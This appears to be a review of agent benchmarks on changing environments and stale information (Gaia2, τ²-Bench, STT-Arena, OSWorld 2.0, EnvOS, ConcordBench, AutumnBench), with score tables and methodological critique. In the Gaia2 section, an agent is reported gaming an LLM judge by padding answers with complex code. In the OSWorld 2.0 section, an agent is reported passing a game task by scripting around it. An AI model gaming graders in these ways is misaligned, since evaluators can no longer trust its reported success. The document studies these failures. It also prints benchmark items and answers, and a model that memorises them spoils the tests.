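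- Execution: make a long series of changes, such as adding a year to the age of every contact aged 24 or younger.
- Search: answer a question from facts in several apps.
- Ambiguity: recognise that a request is contradictory, impossible or unclear, and tell the user.
- Adaptability: change the plan when an earlier action has consequences, such as a friend's reply.
- Time: act at the right moment.

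Two more categories reuse 160 of these scenarios. Noise adds failing tools and irrelevant events, and Agent2Agent puts other agents between the main agent and the apps.

Each scenario has a schedule of events, which can happen at a fixed time or after another event. In one example, the user asks the agent to get the family's streaming password from their mother and send it to their father as soon as it arrives. The agent asks for it in the chat app and later checks there for the answer, but the mother replies by email. The agent has to stop searching the chat app, read the email and forward the password. The simulated clock includes the time the model takes to write its output. If the agent calls a "wait" tool, the simulation jumps from event to event, so a scenario that covers hours can run in minutes.

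By default, Gaia2 notifies the agent of many of these changes, including new emails and messages, calendar changes made by someone else, and orders cancelled by a shop or driver. In the Adaptability scenarios, the instruction also prepares the agent for the change. In one scenario, the agent must arrange a property viewing with a friend, and the instruction covers what to do if the friend suggests another property or time. The friend replies only after the agent has reported that the first part of the task is done. The category therefore mainly tests whether an agent can carry out a conditional instruction after it is notified of an event.

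Some Time tasks require more initiative. In one, the agent must buy the user a pair of red running shoes in size 6 as soon as the shop offers them for under $100. By default, the agent gets no notifications about new products, so it must keep checking the shop.

### A grader for every change

Gaia2's grader compares the agent's actions with a solution written by an annotator. It checks only "write" actions, which change something, so the agent can read without limit. The agent must use the same write tools as the annotated solution, the same number of times. Details such as an email's identifier must match exactly, while a language model judges whether free text has the right content. Actions must follow a set order only if they depend on each other.

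If the annotator scheduled an action after a certain delay, the agent must also take it no more than 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late. For example, if the user says to order a cab when nobody has replied after three minutes, the agent must order it between 2:55 and 3:25.

The grader matched human labels on 98% of 450 runs, compared with 72% for a language model judging alone. When the grader passed a run, it was right 99% of the time. It can also tell apart runs that end in the same state. For example, an agent that puts an appointment in the wrong place and then corrects it fails, while one that gets it right the first time passes. An agent that does nothing could pass in τ-bench but cannot pass here, because every annotated solution includes at least a message to the user.

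A drawback of this strictness is that an agent fails if it sends the right message through a different messaging app. The language-model judge can also be fooled. When Froger and colleagues used the grader to train an agent, the agent learned to fill its answers with increasingly complex code, which the judge wrongly accepted. They added a check on the style of the answer to stop this.

### What the scores show about change and speed

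The table shows success rates in per cent, averaged over three runs. "High", "low" and "minimal" are settings for how much GPT-5 reasons before it acts.

| Model | Execution | Search | Ambiguity | Adaptability | Time | Noise | Overall, all seven categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 69.2 | 79.6 | 51.9 | 40.4 | 0.0 | 35.4 | 42.1 |
| GPT-5 (low) | 52.7 | 64.2 | 39.6 | 30.2 | 2.3 | 28.3 | 34.6 |
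| GPT-5 (minimal) | 31.9 | 26.2 | 20.6 | 19.2 | 5.2 | 13.1 | 18.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 62.1 | 60.6 | 27.3 | 42.1 | 8.5 | 31.2 | 37.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2 | 57.7 | 18.1 | 17.5 | 7.3 | 20.4 | 25.8 |
| Kimi-K2 | 34.2 | 36.0 | 8.3 | 24.0 | 0.8 | 18.8 | 20.1 |

All these models date from 2025, so their absolute scores are a poor guide to the best systems of late 2026. More reasoning raised GPT-5's score in every column of the table except Time, where it fell from 5.2% to zero.

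To test whether slowness caused the failures, Froger and colleagues reran the Time scenarios without counting the model's thinking time. GPT-5 (high) rose from 0.0% to 34.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4 without extended thinking rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. GPT-5 (high) therefore failed about a third of the scenarios only because it was too slow, and it failed the other two thirds even when its thinking time didn't count. The harness may have caused some of those remaining failures, since it allows only one action at a time and some scenarios need several within a short window.

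GPT-5 (high) scores much lower on Adaptability than on Execution, but the drop could come from having more to do, not from coping badly with change. An Adaptability scenario has at least two parts, and the agent must get them all right. If there were two parts, each as hard as an average Execution scenario, and the change itself caused no trouble, GPT-5 (high) would pass 0.692², or 48%. Its actual score was 40.4%. For the other five rows, the actual score is higher than the calculated one, such as 42.1% against 39% for Claude Sonnet 4. The parts may well be easier than whole Execution scenarios, so this doesn't prove that change is harmless.

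### When the user makes the change

In two other benchmarks, the situation also changes during a task, but the user causes the change. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) adds a telecom help desk to the customer-service tasks of τ-bench. The simulated customer has a simulated phone and 30 tools for inspecting it and changing its settings. The agent can look up the account and switch on roaming, for example, but only the customer can turn off airplane mode. The agent and the customer take turns, so nothing changes while either is thinking.

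The agent can't see the customer's phone and has to keep track of its state from what the customer reports. GPT-4.1 solved 34% of these tasks, o4-mini 42% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 49%. To separate the difficulty of working with a customer from the difficulty of the problem itself, Barres and colleagues also tested the agent with all the tools and no customer. GPT-4.1 then scored 18 points higher and o4-mini 25. With a customer, agents solved almost none of the tasks that needed more than seven actions. In 3 of 50 conversations that the researchers checked by hand, the simulated customer made a mistake that prevented a solution, so some failures were not the agent's fault.

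In InterruptBench, the user's goal changes. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, rewrote 165 WebArena tasks so that the first request is incomplete, wrong or too restrictive. The user corrects it during the run, by default at 60% of the number of actions the agent took without an interruption. These are the success rates for Claude Opus 4.5, the best of six models, calculated from the paper's counts:

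| The user's message | Agent receives it | Agent never receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a missing detail | 55% | 13% |
| Corrects a mistake | 54% | 2% |
| Withdraws a requirement | 52% | 30% |

The agent clearly uses the message. But the last column is only a lower bound, because those agents worked on one request and the grader judged them on another. Measuring how much an interruption hurts performance would require a comparison with agents that received the correct request at the start. Without it, the difficulty of the web tasks alone could explain the remaining failures.

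Zou and colleagues also report that strong models do better when the interruption comes late, while weaker ones do worse. The evidence for the weaker models is unreliable because Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 have identical published scores on every website at three of the four interruption points, which looks like a copying error.

One of their cases does resemble a failure of state tracking. A user asks whether walking or driving to a university is quicker, then adds that the trip starts at Randyland, a museum in Pittsburgh. The unsuccessful agent acknowledges the message but doesn't replace the starting point it had already entered in the map's "From" field. It treats the old entry as current and reports times for the wrong route.

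InterruptBench and τ²-bench don't test whether an agent would discover a change that nobody mentions. In InterruptBench, the state of the website stays the same and the agent receives its new goal in a message. In τ²-bench, the state changes, but usually because the agent asked for it, and the customer then says what happened. An agent could do well on both by reading its messages carefully, without rechecking any facts.

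### STT-Arena: a trigger in the middle of the task

*STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to changing the environment silently. Each of its 227 tasks contains a trigger with a condition and an effect. When the current state, time and place meet the condition, the environment applies the effect, which can alter a fact or make a tool unavailable. The simulated user does not volunteer that anything has happened.

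Their leading example is an agent that must buy the cheapest flight while prices change. Suppose flight A costs $180 and flight B costs $210. The agent chooses A, enters the passenger's details and asks for A's full fare before paying. The price change is triggered when the details are complete and there is no ticket yet, so A's price now rises to $260, and the reply to the agent's query shows the new price. An agent that reads the reply goes back to the list and buys B, while one that sticks to its plan buys A and fails, because the grader checks for the cheapest ticket. Without the trigger, both agents would have bought A and passed.

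The changes fall into nine kinds, three in each of these groups:

- Changes in time: a hotel booking times out, an airline moves a flight forward so that the passenger misses a transfer, or a promotional offer ends at midnight.
- Changes in place: a reserved vehicle moves to another depot, a locked-down warehouse stops all deliveries, or new customs rules close a route.
- Changes in both: demand draws cars away from residential areas, a failure at one hub disrupts stock elsewhere, or a medical sample misses its handover.

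A language model, Qwen3.5-397B, wrote the environments and tasks. One agent then planned a solution as if nothing would change, and another checked that the trigger fired during that plan and caused the plan to fail. Three people then reviewed the tasks. Because the plan that ignores the change fails, a pass is stronger evidence of adaptation, as with the altered terminal tasks.

In 30 of the tasks, the change makes success impossible. The agent passes only if it recognises this and tells the user, and a language model judges whether it did. This avoids the refund problem in τ-bench, where an agent could pass without telling the user anything. However, an agent that called every task impossible would still score 13.2% overall if the judge accepted this, slightly more than GPT-5.4-mini's 12.9%.

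The changes in STT-Arena depend on what the agent does. In their instructions for building the environments, Hui and colleagues place each trigger inside an operation that reads the state. In the flight example, the price changes when the agent asks about the fare, and would not change if the agent spent an hour thinking instead. So the benchmark tests whether an agent revises its plan after seeing new facts, but not how quickly it does so.

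### STT-Arena's scores and the 4B model

These are success rates in per cent, averaged over three runs. Easy tasks need at most one corrective action, and hard ones need a new plan for the whole task.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Impossible | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.8 | 31.3 | 23.7 | 52.2 | 35.39 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.9 | 29.9 | 24.3 | 52.2 | 34.51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.6 | 30.4 | 21.5 | 52.2 | 33.19 |
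| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 36.6 | 27.9 | 15.8 | 63.3 | 32.16 |
| STT-Agent-4B | 29.1 | 19.9 | 14.1 | 64.4 | 27.17 |
| Qwen3-4B, before this training | 18.3 | 9.5 | 2.8 | 10.0 | 10.57 |

Even the best model failed more than half of the easy tasks. Three models got eight tries at each task, and one success counted as solving it. The extra tries helped, but the best of the three still solved less than half.

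Hui and colleagues trained STT-Agent-4B, a model with four billion parameters, on tasks from the same pipeline. Their abstract claims that it "outperforms frontier LLMs", but their results do not support this. It scored 27.17%, below eight other models, including all five closed ones. It beat several much larger open models, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 26.29%, and more than doubled the score of the model it started from. Part of that gain came from the impossible tasks. On the solvable tasks alone, it succeeded 21.5% of the time, compared with 32.8% for Claude Opus 4.6.

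Hui and colleagues compared successful and failed runs and found three recurring kinds of failure. In one, which they call "stale-state execution", the agent carries on with a plan that the change has invalidated. In another, the agent notices that something is wrong but misjudges the cause. For example, one agent tried to book a flight through Amsterdam after a new visa rule had made the passenger ineligible. It mistook the rejection for a formatting error and retried with the passenger's number written in different ways, then chose a route through Frankfurt, where the same rule applied.

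In the remaining kind of failure, the agent doesn't check the result. One agent had to deliver 500 doses of vaccine when the cooling at its main warehouse failed. It found 320 doses at a second warehouse, sent them and declared the task complete, although a third warehouse had 200.

The case the paper gives for stale-state execution is a poor example of stale information. The agent had to start irrigating a field and assumed that an irrigation schedule existed. When the system replied that it could find none, the agent tried more than 20 other names for the schedule. But the agent had never seen such a schedule, so its belief was wrong from the start, not outdated. Ignoring its observations is a real fault, but the agent could have done the same in an environment that never changed.

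### Missed change, slow response or hard task?

Hui and colleagues also removed the triggers from their tasks and restored the original success criteria. All four models they compared did better on these unchanging versions, and the models' ranking changed. So the changes cause some of the failures, and a score from an unchanging environment doesn't reliably predict which model will handle changes best. But the comparison can't show whether an agent failed because it missed the change, because it noticed the change but couldn't find a new plan, or because the new plan was harder to carry out than the old one. The new plan may be harder even for an agent that knew about the change from the start. The results by kind of change suggest that this difficulty matters, since models coped well when cars moved to another area and badly when one failure caused others.

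Slow thinking explains many failures in Gaia2, but it can't explain any in STT-Arena, where the environment pauses while the agent thinks. An agent can also be slow because it takes too many steps before it reconsiders. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses harnesses in which a coordinating agent delegates work to other agents and can revise their instructions only when they finish. If a delegated job takes at least H steps, and the agent must respond to a problem within d steps to recover, the chance of a timely response is at most d/H. With 20 steps and a window of five, that is at most one in four. The paper's method lets the delegated agents pause and ask for new instructions at any point, which raised success by an average of 9.1% over the best alternative on three benchmarks, including Gaia2. That average doesn't show how much of the gain came from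 handling changes.

Four versions of the same task would separate the other explanations:

- Unchanged: the facts stay as they were.
- Changed from the start: the new facts already hold when the agent begins.
- Announced change: the facts change during the run and the agent receives a message about it.
- Silent change: the facts change during the run and the agent must find out for itself.

If an agent scores lower when the task starts with the new facts than on the unchanged task, the drop measures added difficulty. A further drop when the change is announced midway measures how much having to revise a plan lowers the score. Any drop from the announced version to the silent one measures how often the agent misses the change. Running the announced and silent versions with the clock stopped would then show the effect of speed.

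Neither benchmark has the full set of versions. STT-Arena has the unchanged and silent versions, so the gap between their scores combines all three losses. Gaia2 can stop the clock, and ARE's adjustable notifications would let testers run the same scenario with and without an announcement, but its published scores by category use the default setting. In the altered terminal tasks, where the facts were new from the start, a short note recovered most of the loss. That result doesn't show whether a note would help as much when the facts change after the agent has seen them, because the agent must then stop trusting information that used to be correct.

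## OSWorld 2.0 and EnvOS: information that goes out of date during a task

The longer a task takes, the more likely it is that something the agent read at the start is out of date by the time it acts. OSWorld 2.0 includes such changes in desktop tasks that take a person an hour or more. EnvOS is a much smaller test in which one value changes after the agent has seen it. Its developers also checked that the change happened and recorded what reached the agent.

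### From two-minute tasks to long workflows

The first OSWorld, from 2024, tests agents on a real desktop with programs such as a browser, a spreadsheet and an image editor. A typical task takes a person about two minutes and an agent about 30 steps, which leaves little time for information to go out of date. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the benchmark.

In *OSWorld 2.0*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that such scores overstate what agents can do at work. Their benchmark, released in June 2026, has 108 workflows that take a person a median of 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task. The best agent in the paper, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks, at about $72 each.

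In one task, the agent must claim travel expenses for a conference and a talk. The receipts are in an email inbox, the charges in a bank account, and a guideline explains which account code goes with each expense. The user's employee number appears only in an earlier expense report. A new email that changes the claim can arrive while the agent is working. In one run that the paper describes in detail, the agent took 493 steps across five applications.

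### Mid-task messages, hidden state and partial scores

The employee number is an example of what Yuan and colleagues call implicit state, information that the instruction leaves out and that has no single obvious source. They count 43 tasks with implicit state. The employee number doesn't change, so the agent only has to find it and remember it.

In ten tasks, including the expenses claim, new information arrives during the run as an email or a chat message. In another of the ten, which concerns purchase orders, a manager starts by posting budget rules and approved vendors in a chat channel. Later messages make an exception for one item, then raise the hardware budget and replace the approved vendor. An agent that read the channel only at the start would fill in the form by outdated rules and get it wrong. Unlike the changes in STT-Arena, these are announced in messages, but the agent has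 to keep checking the channel to see them.

The grader checks the final state against an average of about 27 checkpoints per task, regardless of order. The partial score gives weighted credit for each checkpoint passed, while full completion requires passing all of them. If an agent had an independent 95% chance of passing each of 27 equally weighted checkpoints, its partial score would average 95%, but it would complete only 25% of tasks (0.95²⁷). An agent that misses one message can therefore lose little partial credit and still fail to complete the task. Claude Opus 4.8's average partial score was 54.8%.

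Most checkpoints are ordinary programs. The rest, which account for 11.5% of the total score, use language models to judge things such as whether an email suits its context.

### Scores by type of difficulty

Yuan and colleagues labelled every task with one or more of ten types of difficulty. Each cell below gives the partial score, then the share of tasks fully completed, in per cent.

| Type of difficulty | Tasks | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Sonnet 4.6 |
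|---|---|---|---|---|
| New messages during the task | 10 | 45.1 / 30.0 | 46.2 / 30.0 | 22.0 / 10.0 |
| Information the instruction leaves out | 43 | 50.4 / 18.6 | 47.3 / 14.0 | 37.0 / 9.3 |
| Many items to keep consistent | 43 | 52.5 / 11.6 | 50.6 / 14.0 | 46.7 / 11.6 |
| Conflicting or outdated sources | 39 | 48.0 / 15.4 | 51.4 / 20.5 | 42.4 / 12.8 |
| Facts spread over several sources | 46 | 52.9 / 13.0 | 52.4 / 13.0 | 45.8 / 10.9 |
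| Precise visual positioning | 45 | 43.9 / 13.3 | 51.2 / 11.1 | 36.5 / 8.9 |
| Editing images, sound, video or 3D models | 30 | 44.0 / 13.3 | 47.0 / 6.7 | 37.5 / 6.7 |
| Following a tutorial | 22 | 43.2 / 9.1 | 37.5 / 9.1 | 43.5 / 13.6 |
| A screen that moves between look and click | 6 | 36.1 / 33.3 | 57.8 / 50.0 | 4.7 / 0.0 |
| Missing facts that only the user can supply | 6 | 52.0 / 16.7 | 43.1 / 16.7 | 51.9 / 16.7 |

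These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that agents score lowest on the first four types, which all require them to recover or maintain hidden state. Opus 4.7 had its lowest partial scores on moving screens and tutorials, and GPT-5.5 on tutorials and missing facts. Both models fully completed three of the ten tasks with new messages, compared with 13% to 14% of tasks overall. Only Sonnet 4.6 did much worse when messages arrived, with a partial score of 22.0% compared with 41.5% overall. These results are tentative because only ten tasks involved new messages.

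Task length made a clearer difference. GPT-5.5 completed 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and Opus 4.7 completed 20%. Neither completed any of the 17 tasks that take 163 minutes or more.

Later results come from a different harness, described in *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which divides the work among three roles. A manager keeps a written record of the task state and chooses the next job, an executor does the job in a fresh context, and an auditor inspects the result but cannot change it. The record marks a job as complete only when the auditor's findings support it. With this harness, Qwen 3.7-Plus completed nine OSWorld 2.0 tasks (8.3%), up from three (2.8%). On a subset of 34 tasks, Opus 4.7's score rose from 20.0% to 34.3%, a gain of about five tasks.

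Better state tracking may explain part of the improvement, but the harness's separate tools for the screen and the command line, and the extra computation used by repeated checks, may also contribute. An audit also does not prevent stale information, because a fact can change after the auditor verifies it. These scores are for models available by the summer of 2026, so they are a poor guide to the best agents at the end of the year.

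### Why the scores can't explain the misses

Three agents failed the purchase-order task. MiniMax M3 found most of the early rules but missed a late approval for Salesforce software. Opus 4.7 handled the spreadsheet correctly but missed the same approval. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet file directly and overwrote a protected row.

The misses by MiniMax M3 and Opus 4.7 show that agents can overlook a change, but a score can't show why. The agent may never have reopened the channel, may have read the message and forgotten it a hundred steps later, or may have decided that the item was already settled. To help narrow this down, Yuan and colleagues used logs to label whether each agent handled a difficulty, failed because of it or never really faced it. But they did not run the same task without the new message, so they could not measure how many failures the change caused. Most tasks also combine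 several difficulties, so an agent that loses track of the receipts may fail before the message matters.

A passing score can also be misleading. GPT-5.5 passed a task built around a continuously moving browser game by inserting a script that read the picture and pressed the keys, so it never had to follow the game from screenshots. In a visa task, Opus 4.7 lost points because of a grading error. It noticed that a bank certificate showed $12,000 when the programme cost $18,000, asked the user for a new certificate and checked it, but the evaluator mishandled the format of a value.

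Information can also go out of date within seconds. On a travel site, a pop-up keeps moving while the agent reasons about a screenshot. The agent correctly locates the close button in the screenshot, but the button has moved by the time the agent clicks. A faster response might help here, but better memory would not.

### EnvOS: changing a value after the agent has seen it

Kadu, Gopal and colleagues designed *EnvOS* (October 2026) to make failures easier to interpret. The agent works through a browser in a simulated workplace. It opens a page that shows a value, and the record behind that page changes the next time the agent requests a particular form. The agent then makes a decision that depends on the value. The original page stays available and shows the new value, so the agent can always check.

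In the insurance trial, the agent must approve a claim for the right amount:

approved amount = min(amount claimed − deductible, current limit)

In one of the ten cases, the customer claims 2,769.51 and the deductible is 75.00, which leaves 2,694.51. The policy page first shows a limit of 1,550.00, but after the agent has seen it, the limit rises to 3,050.00. The correct payment is now the full 2,694.51, because it is below the new limit. An agent that uses the old limit approves 1,550.00 and underpays the customer by 1,144.51. In another case, 3,856.18 remains after the deductible and the limit falls from 6,725.00 to 1,700.00, so an agent that uses the old limit overpays by 2,156.18.

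An agent that copies the new limit also fails the first case, since it would approve 3,050.00. Kadu and colleagues ran a script that always enters the limit it was last shown. It failed all ten cases when the new limit did not appear at the approval step, and passed seven when it did. A model could therefore improve a great deal without doing the calculation. The other three cases test whether it does the calculation, because their correct answers differ from the new limit.

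In the clinic trial, the agent must use emails, a calendar and a booking site to find and confirm a suitable appointment. After the agent has seen a session's location, that location changes. Kadu and colleagues varied what the agent saw at the confirmation step: nothing extra, a reminder to verify the session and a link to its page, or the reminder and link plus the current location.

### What the agents did with the old value

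| Trial and model | Nothing shown | Reminder and link | Current value shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, Claude Opus 5 | 0/16 | 2/16 | 15/16 |
| Insurance, Claude Opus 5 | 10/10 | not tested | 10/10 |
| Insurance, Claude Sonnet 5 | 1/10 | not tested | 9/10 |
| Insurance, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0/10 | not tested | 5/10 |

Opus 5 acted on the old location in all 16 clinic runs with nothing shown. The reminder hardly helped, and the agent followed the link in it in only one of 16 runs. With the current location on the screen, Opus 5 succeeded in all but one run, where it never completed a booking. So it could use the new information but rarely looked for it.

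The difference in results between giving the agent a reminder and showing it the current value is unlikely to be chance. The statistical test uses only the 13 tasks on which the two conditions gave different results. In all 13, the agent succeeded only when it saw the value. If seeing the value made no difference, each task would be equally likely to favor either condition, and the probability of all 13 favoring the same one would be 2 × 0.5¹³, or 0.00024. After correction for the paper's 12 tests, this rises to 0.0029. The reminder alone produced a gain of two tasks, which could easily be chance.

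Sonnet 5's improvement on insurance claims is less certain. It did better with the limit shown in all eight cases where the outcome differed, giving a p-value of 0.0078, which meets the standard the researchers set before the trial. Correcting for all 12 tests raises the p-value to 0.078, above the usual threshold of 0.05, although the researchers chose this correction only after seeing the insurance results. Sonnet 5 may have done better than its score suggests. In its one failure with the limit shown, it approved the right amount but wrote its report in the wrong format. It also passed all three cases that the copying script failed.

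Gemini's gain of five cases is inconclusive (p = 0.0625). In the five cases it still failed, it used all 40 actions without approving an amount. It also received screenshots differently from the Claude models, so the rows are not a fair ranking of the models.

Opus 5 failed every clinic task when nothing was shown but passed every insurance task under the same condition, probably because the instructions differed. The insurance instructions require the agent to use the limit "as it stands when you approve", and Opus 5 reopened the policy page after the change in all ten runs. The clinic instructions contain no such hint. Sonnet 5 received the same insurance instruction but reopened the page in only one of ten runs when nothing was shown, so the wording alone is not enough to make every agent check again.

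The value changed in every condition the researchers compared, so the trials measure the effect of showing the agent something, not how much the change itself lowers success. The researchers also ran each task only once per condition. A planned clinic trial with Sonnet 5 was not finished, and its results support no conclusion.

### Checking the change, its delivery and the grader

A failure in such a trial could also come from a faulty test. If the location changed before the agent first opened the page, the agent never held outdated information. If the promised notice never reached the model, the agent can't have ignored it. Before testing a model, Kadu and colleagues therefore checked four things:

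- The change: it happens exactly once, after the page has shown the old value, and affects only the intended record.
- Delivery: the notice shows the updated value and reaches the agent only in the conditions that include it.
- Solvability: a scripted solution completes every generated task after the change, while scripts that use the old value fail.
- The grader: it accepts valid records of runs and rejects deliberately damaged ones.

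A check that could not run did not count as passed. After each run, a program first tested whether the run was valid, and only then whether the agent had succeeded. A run cut short by a server error was replaced, while one in which the agent used up its actions counted as a failure. The logs record separately which pages the server sent and which screenshots reached the model, but neither record shows that the model understood them.

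These precautions exposed 11 defects during development. The researchers had already used the faulty code to score a model's run in seven of those cases.

Other AI models designed damaged records to test the finished pipeline, for example by altering the order of events in a saved log. In the most independent of these tests, an agent based on Gemini designed the cases and wrote the program that produced them. The pipeline caught 25 of the 39 damaged records, accepted 12 as clean and reached no verdict on 2. Simple log checks caught only 4 of the 39. The pipeline also rejected 3 of 16 valid records.

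Kadu and colleagues dispute ten of the 12 wrongly accepted records. Some of their objections are clearly right, since one "damaged" record was identical to the original. But they objected after seeing the scores, so the undisputed result, two wrongly accepted out of 29, is probably too favourable. In one of those two, the status of another patient's appointment had changed in the final data, and the pipeline did not compare that data with its other copies.

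The researchers' own damaged insurance records revealed a more serious gap in the pipeline's checks. The pipeline accepted a record in which the database held the new limit but every later policy page still showed the old one. An agent that checked again would have seen the wrong value and been blamed for the error. The pipeline also accepted a record whose log stopped before the approval. A later reconstruction of the two Claude models' 48 insurance runs found no such fault, so this kind of fault does not explain Sonnet 5's failures.

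### ConcordBench: correcting what the agent has already read

The same problem arises when an agent reads a file that someone else then edits. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, define it precisely. Let oᵢ be what the agent saw when it read a resource R at step i, and let Cⱼ be the text before the model at step j. Then

oᵢ is stale at step j if oᵢ is in Cⱼ and oᵢ ≠ readⱼ(R)

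where readⱼ(R) is what the agent would see if it read R again at step j. By this definition, an old observation remains stale even after the agent has read the new version, as long as the old text is still in its context. The model then has to decide which of the two to believe.

The ConcordBench benchmark has 40 questions whose answers depend on facts in several files. Before the agent starts, the benchmark changes a date, name or other fact in one of the files. As soon as the agent has read the false version, the benchmark restores the true one. The correct answer is the one based on the restored file. The table shows how many questions each model answered correctly with different kinds of help.

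| Model | No help | Alert that a file changed | Must view the differences | Context corrected | File never changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 26 | 36 | 40 | 40 |
| GLM 5.2 | 15 | 23 | 31 | 40 | 40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 | 31 | 38 | 40 | 40 |

The last column shows that the models were able to answer every question. The alert helped with six to eight questions, more than the reminder did in the clinic trial, but many agents still answered from the old text. Requiring agents to view the differences worked better than the alert, but it used 60% to 83% more tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) than giving no help.

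Concord, the method in the fourth column, is software that links each observation to the file it came from. When the file changes slightly, Concord updates the text in the agent's context. When the file changes a lot, Concord removes the old text and prompts the agent to read the file again. Agents used 5% to 15% fewer tokens with Concord than with no help, but still more than when the file never changed.

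Concord's perfect score is weak evidence of the models' own ability to track state, because the software does the tracking for them. Concord also depends on learning about every change. In this test, it monitored the tool used for all edits, but it may get no such signal when a colleague edits something or somebody else's website changes. The scores without help also need careful interpretation, because the questions come from HotpotQA, a public collection based on Wikipedia, and a model may sometimes have known the true answer without looking at the file again.

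Facts an agent has stored can go out of date in the same way. Kadu and colleagues describe *STALE*, by Chao and colleagues (2026), as a study of whether agents recognise that a memory is no longer valid and how this affects what they do next.

### Should an agent check again without being told?

Nobody had told Opus 5 that the session could move, so its score of 0 out of 16 doesn't necessarily show carelessness. A person who had seen the location a minute earlier might not check it again either. For this reason, Kadu and colleagues did not require a second visit to the page for success, and they point out that a failure in this condition doesn't show that the agent ignored an update it knew about.

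An agent should check a value again when q × L is greater than c, where q is the chance that the value has changed since the agent read it, L is the loss from acting on the old value, and c is the time or effort that checking takes. If a dentist's free slot has a 2% chance per minute of going to someone else, and a failed booking loses the user half an hour, waiting one minute creates an expected loss of 36 seconds, so a ten-second check is worthwhile. The address of the practice might change once in ten years, so checking it again after a minute would waste time.

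By this reasoning, the insurance agent should recheck the limit, because the instruction depends on the limit at the time of approval, the approval is final, and reopening the page takes only a few actions. The clinic case is less clear. The location changed in every main run of the experiment, but an agent has little reason to expect such a change on an ordinary booking site. It may also have been trained in environments where checking again never helped.

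Checking everything would add many steps. OSWorld 2.0 tasks already take hundreds of actions, and in ConcordBench the forced comparison of files added between two and three steps on average. A sensible compromise is to check the few facts a decision depends on, just before an action that is hard to undo.

A simple script could follow that rule. By always reopening the policy page before approving, it would pass every insurance case without detecting that anything had changed. To distinguish this habit from good judgment, a benchmark would have to penalize each check, for example with a running clock, and include many facts that rarely change along with a few that often do.

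Even after a last-minute check, the record can change before the final click. The booking site is better placed to guard against this. It can show the current location on the confirmation page, which was enough for Opus 5 in 15 of 16 runs, or refuse a booking if the session has changed since the agent opened it.

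## AutumnBench: asking agents what they have learned about an environment

In the clinic trial, Claude Opus 5 acted on an old location mostly because it never reopened the page. Failures are harder to explain when an agent has seen everything it needs, because it may have misunderstood what it saw or understood it and still chosen the wrong action. AutumnBench tests understanding separately by letting an agent explore a small world without a task and then testing what it learned. Two later studies compare what agents know about a situation with what they do in it.

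### Questions about a whole environment

Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, propose a two-phase protocol called WorldTest. In the first phase, the agent explores without reward. It can reset the environment as often as it likes and decides when to stop. In the second phase, it gets an explicit goal in an altered version of the environment, and its score depends only on what it does there. Before exploring, the agent is told what type of test will follow, but not the details.

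Each test poses an environment-level query, a question about how the environment works as a whole. Formally, the query is a function q that assigns an answer q(M) to every possible environment M. For the dentist's booking system, one such query is whether a patient can hold two bookings at once. An agent that makes only one booking gets the same log whether or not the system allows a second, so the log can't contain the answer. Two successful bookings in one run would show that a patient can hold both, but a refusal might not show the opposite, because the system may have refused for another reason, such as the time of day. The agent therefore has to choose its experiments and combine their results.

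The researchers use a rule, τ(M, ξ) = (M′, R, H), to turn a query into a test. The rule takes the original environment M and the details ξ of one test, and produces the altered environment M′, a scoring rule R and a number of steps H. The agent never has to describe what it knows, so people and programs can take the same test.

### A treasure hunt tested in three ways

One example environment is a treasure hunt on a grid of five by five cells. The arrow keys move a grey probe. A blue bar along the top shows the squared distance from the probe to the nearest treasure, with a random error of −1, 0 or +1. Revealed treasures are gold, and clicking on a hidden one reveals it. AutumnBench, the researchers' collection of grid worlds, has three types of test, which could work like this in the treasure hunt:

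- Hidden region: the agent steps through a recording whose last frames are partly covered, and picks one of six options for the covered cells. Suppose a click reveals a treasure, and the probe then moves away under the cover. The agent needs to know how the keys move the probe and that a revealed treasure stays gold.
- Rule change: the agent acts in an environment that starts out normal, and one rule changes along the way. It must name the first frame that the old rules could not have produced. If the probe is next to a visible treasure, the old rules allow a reading of at most 2. A reading of 2 is no sign of a change, but a reading of 4 is.
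- Planning: the agent sees a target pattern for part of the grid and must produce it without resetting. If the target shows gold where there is now a black cell, the agent must know that it has to click on the treasure, since moving the probe there won't reveal it.

The first and third types are pass or fail. In the rule-change test, the agent gets full credit for naming the right frame or the one before it, and nothing for an earlier frame. If it names frame t when the change came at t*, and x = t/t* is greater than 1, its score is

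1.377 / (1 − x·e⁻ˣ) − 1.178

An agent that takes twice as long as necessary scores 0.71, and even an extremely late answer scores about 0.20.

### How people and models scored

AutumnBench has 43 environments and one test of each type per environment, which makes 129 tasks. Some environments resemble board games or Atari games, and others imitate processes like plant growth. The table shows the models' scores as percentages.

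| Model | Hidden region | Rule change | Planning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 27.9 | 22.2 | 32.6 | 27.5 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30.2 | 9.5 | 34.9 | 25.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.6 | 20.3 | 14.0 | 19.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.6 | 11.6 | 20.9 | 19.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 19.5 | 7.7 | 20.9 | 15.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (tested later) | 44.2 | 19.8 | 55.8 | 39.9 |

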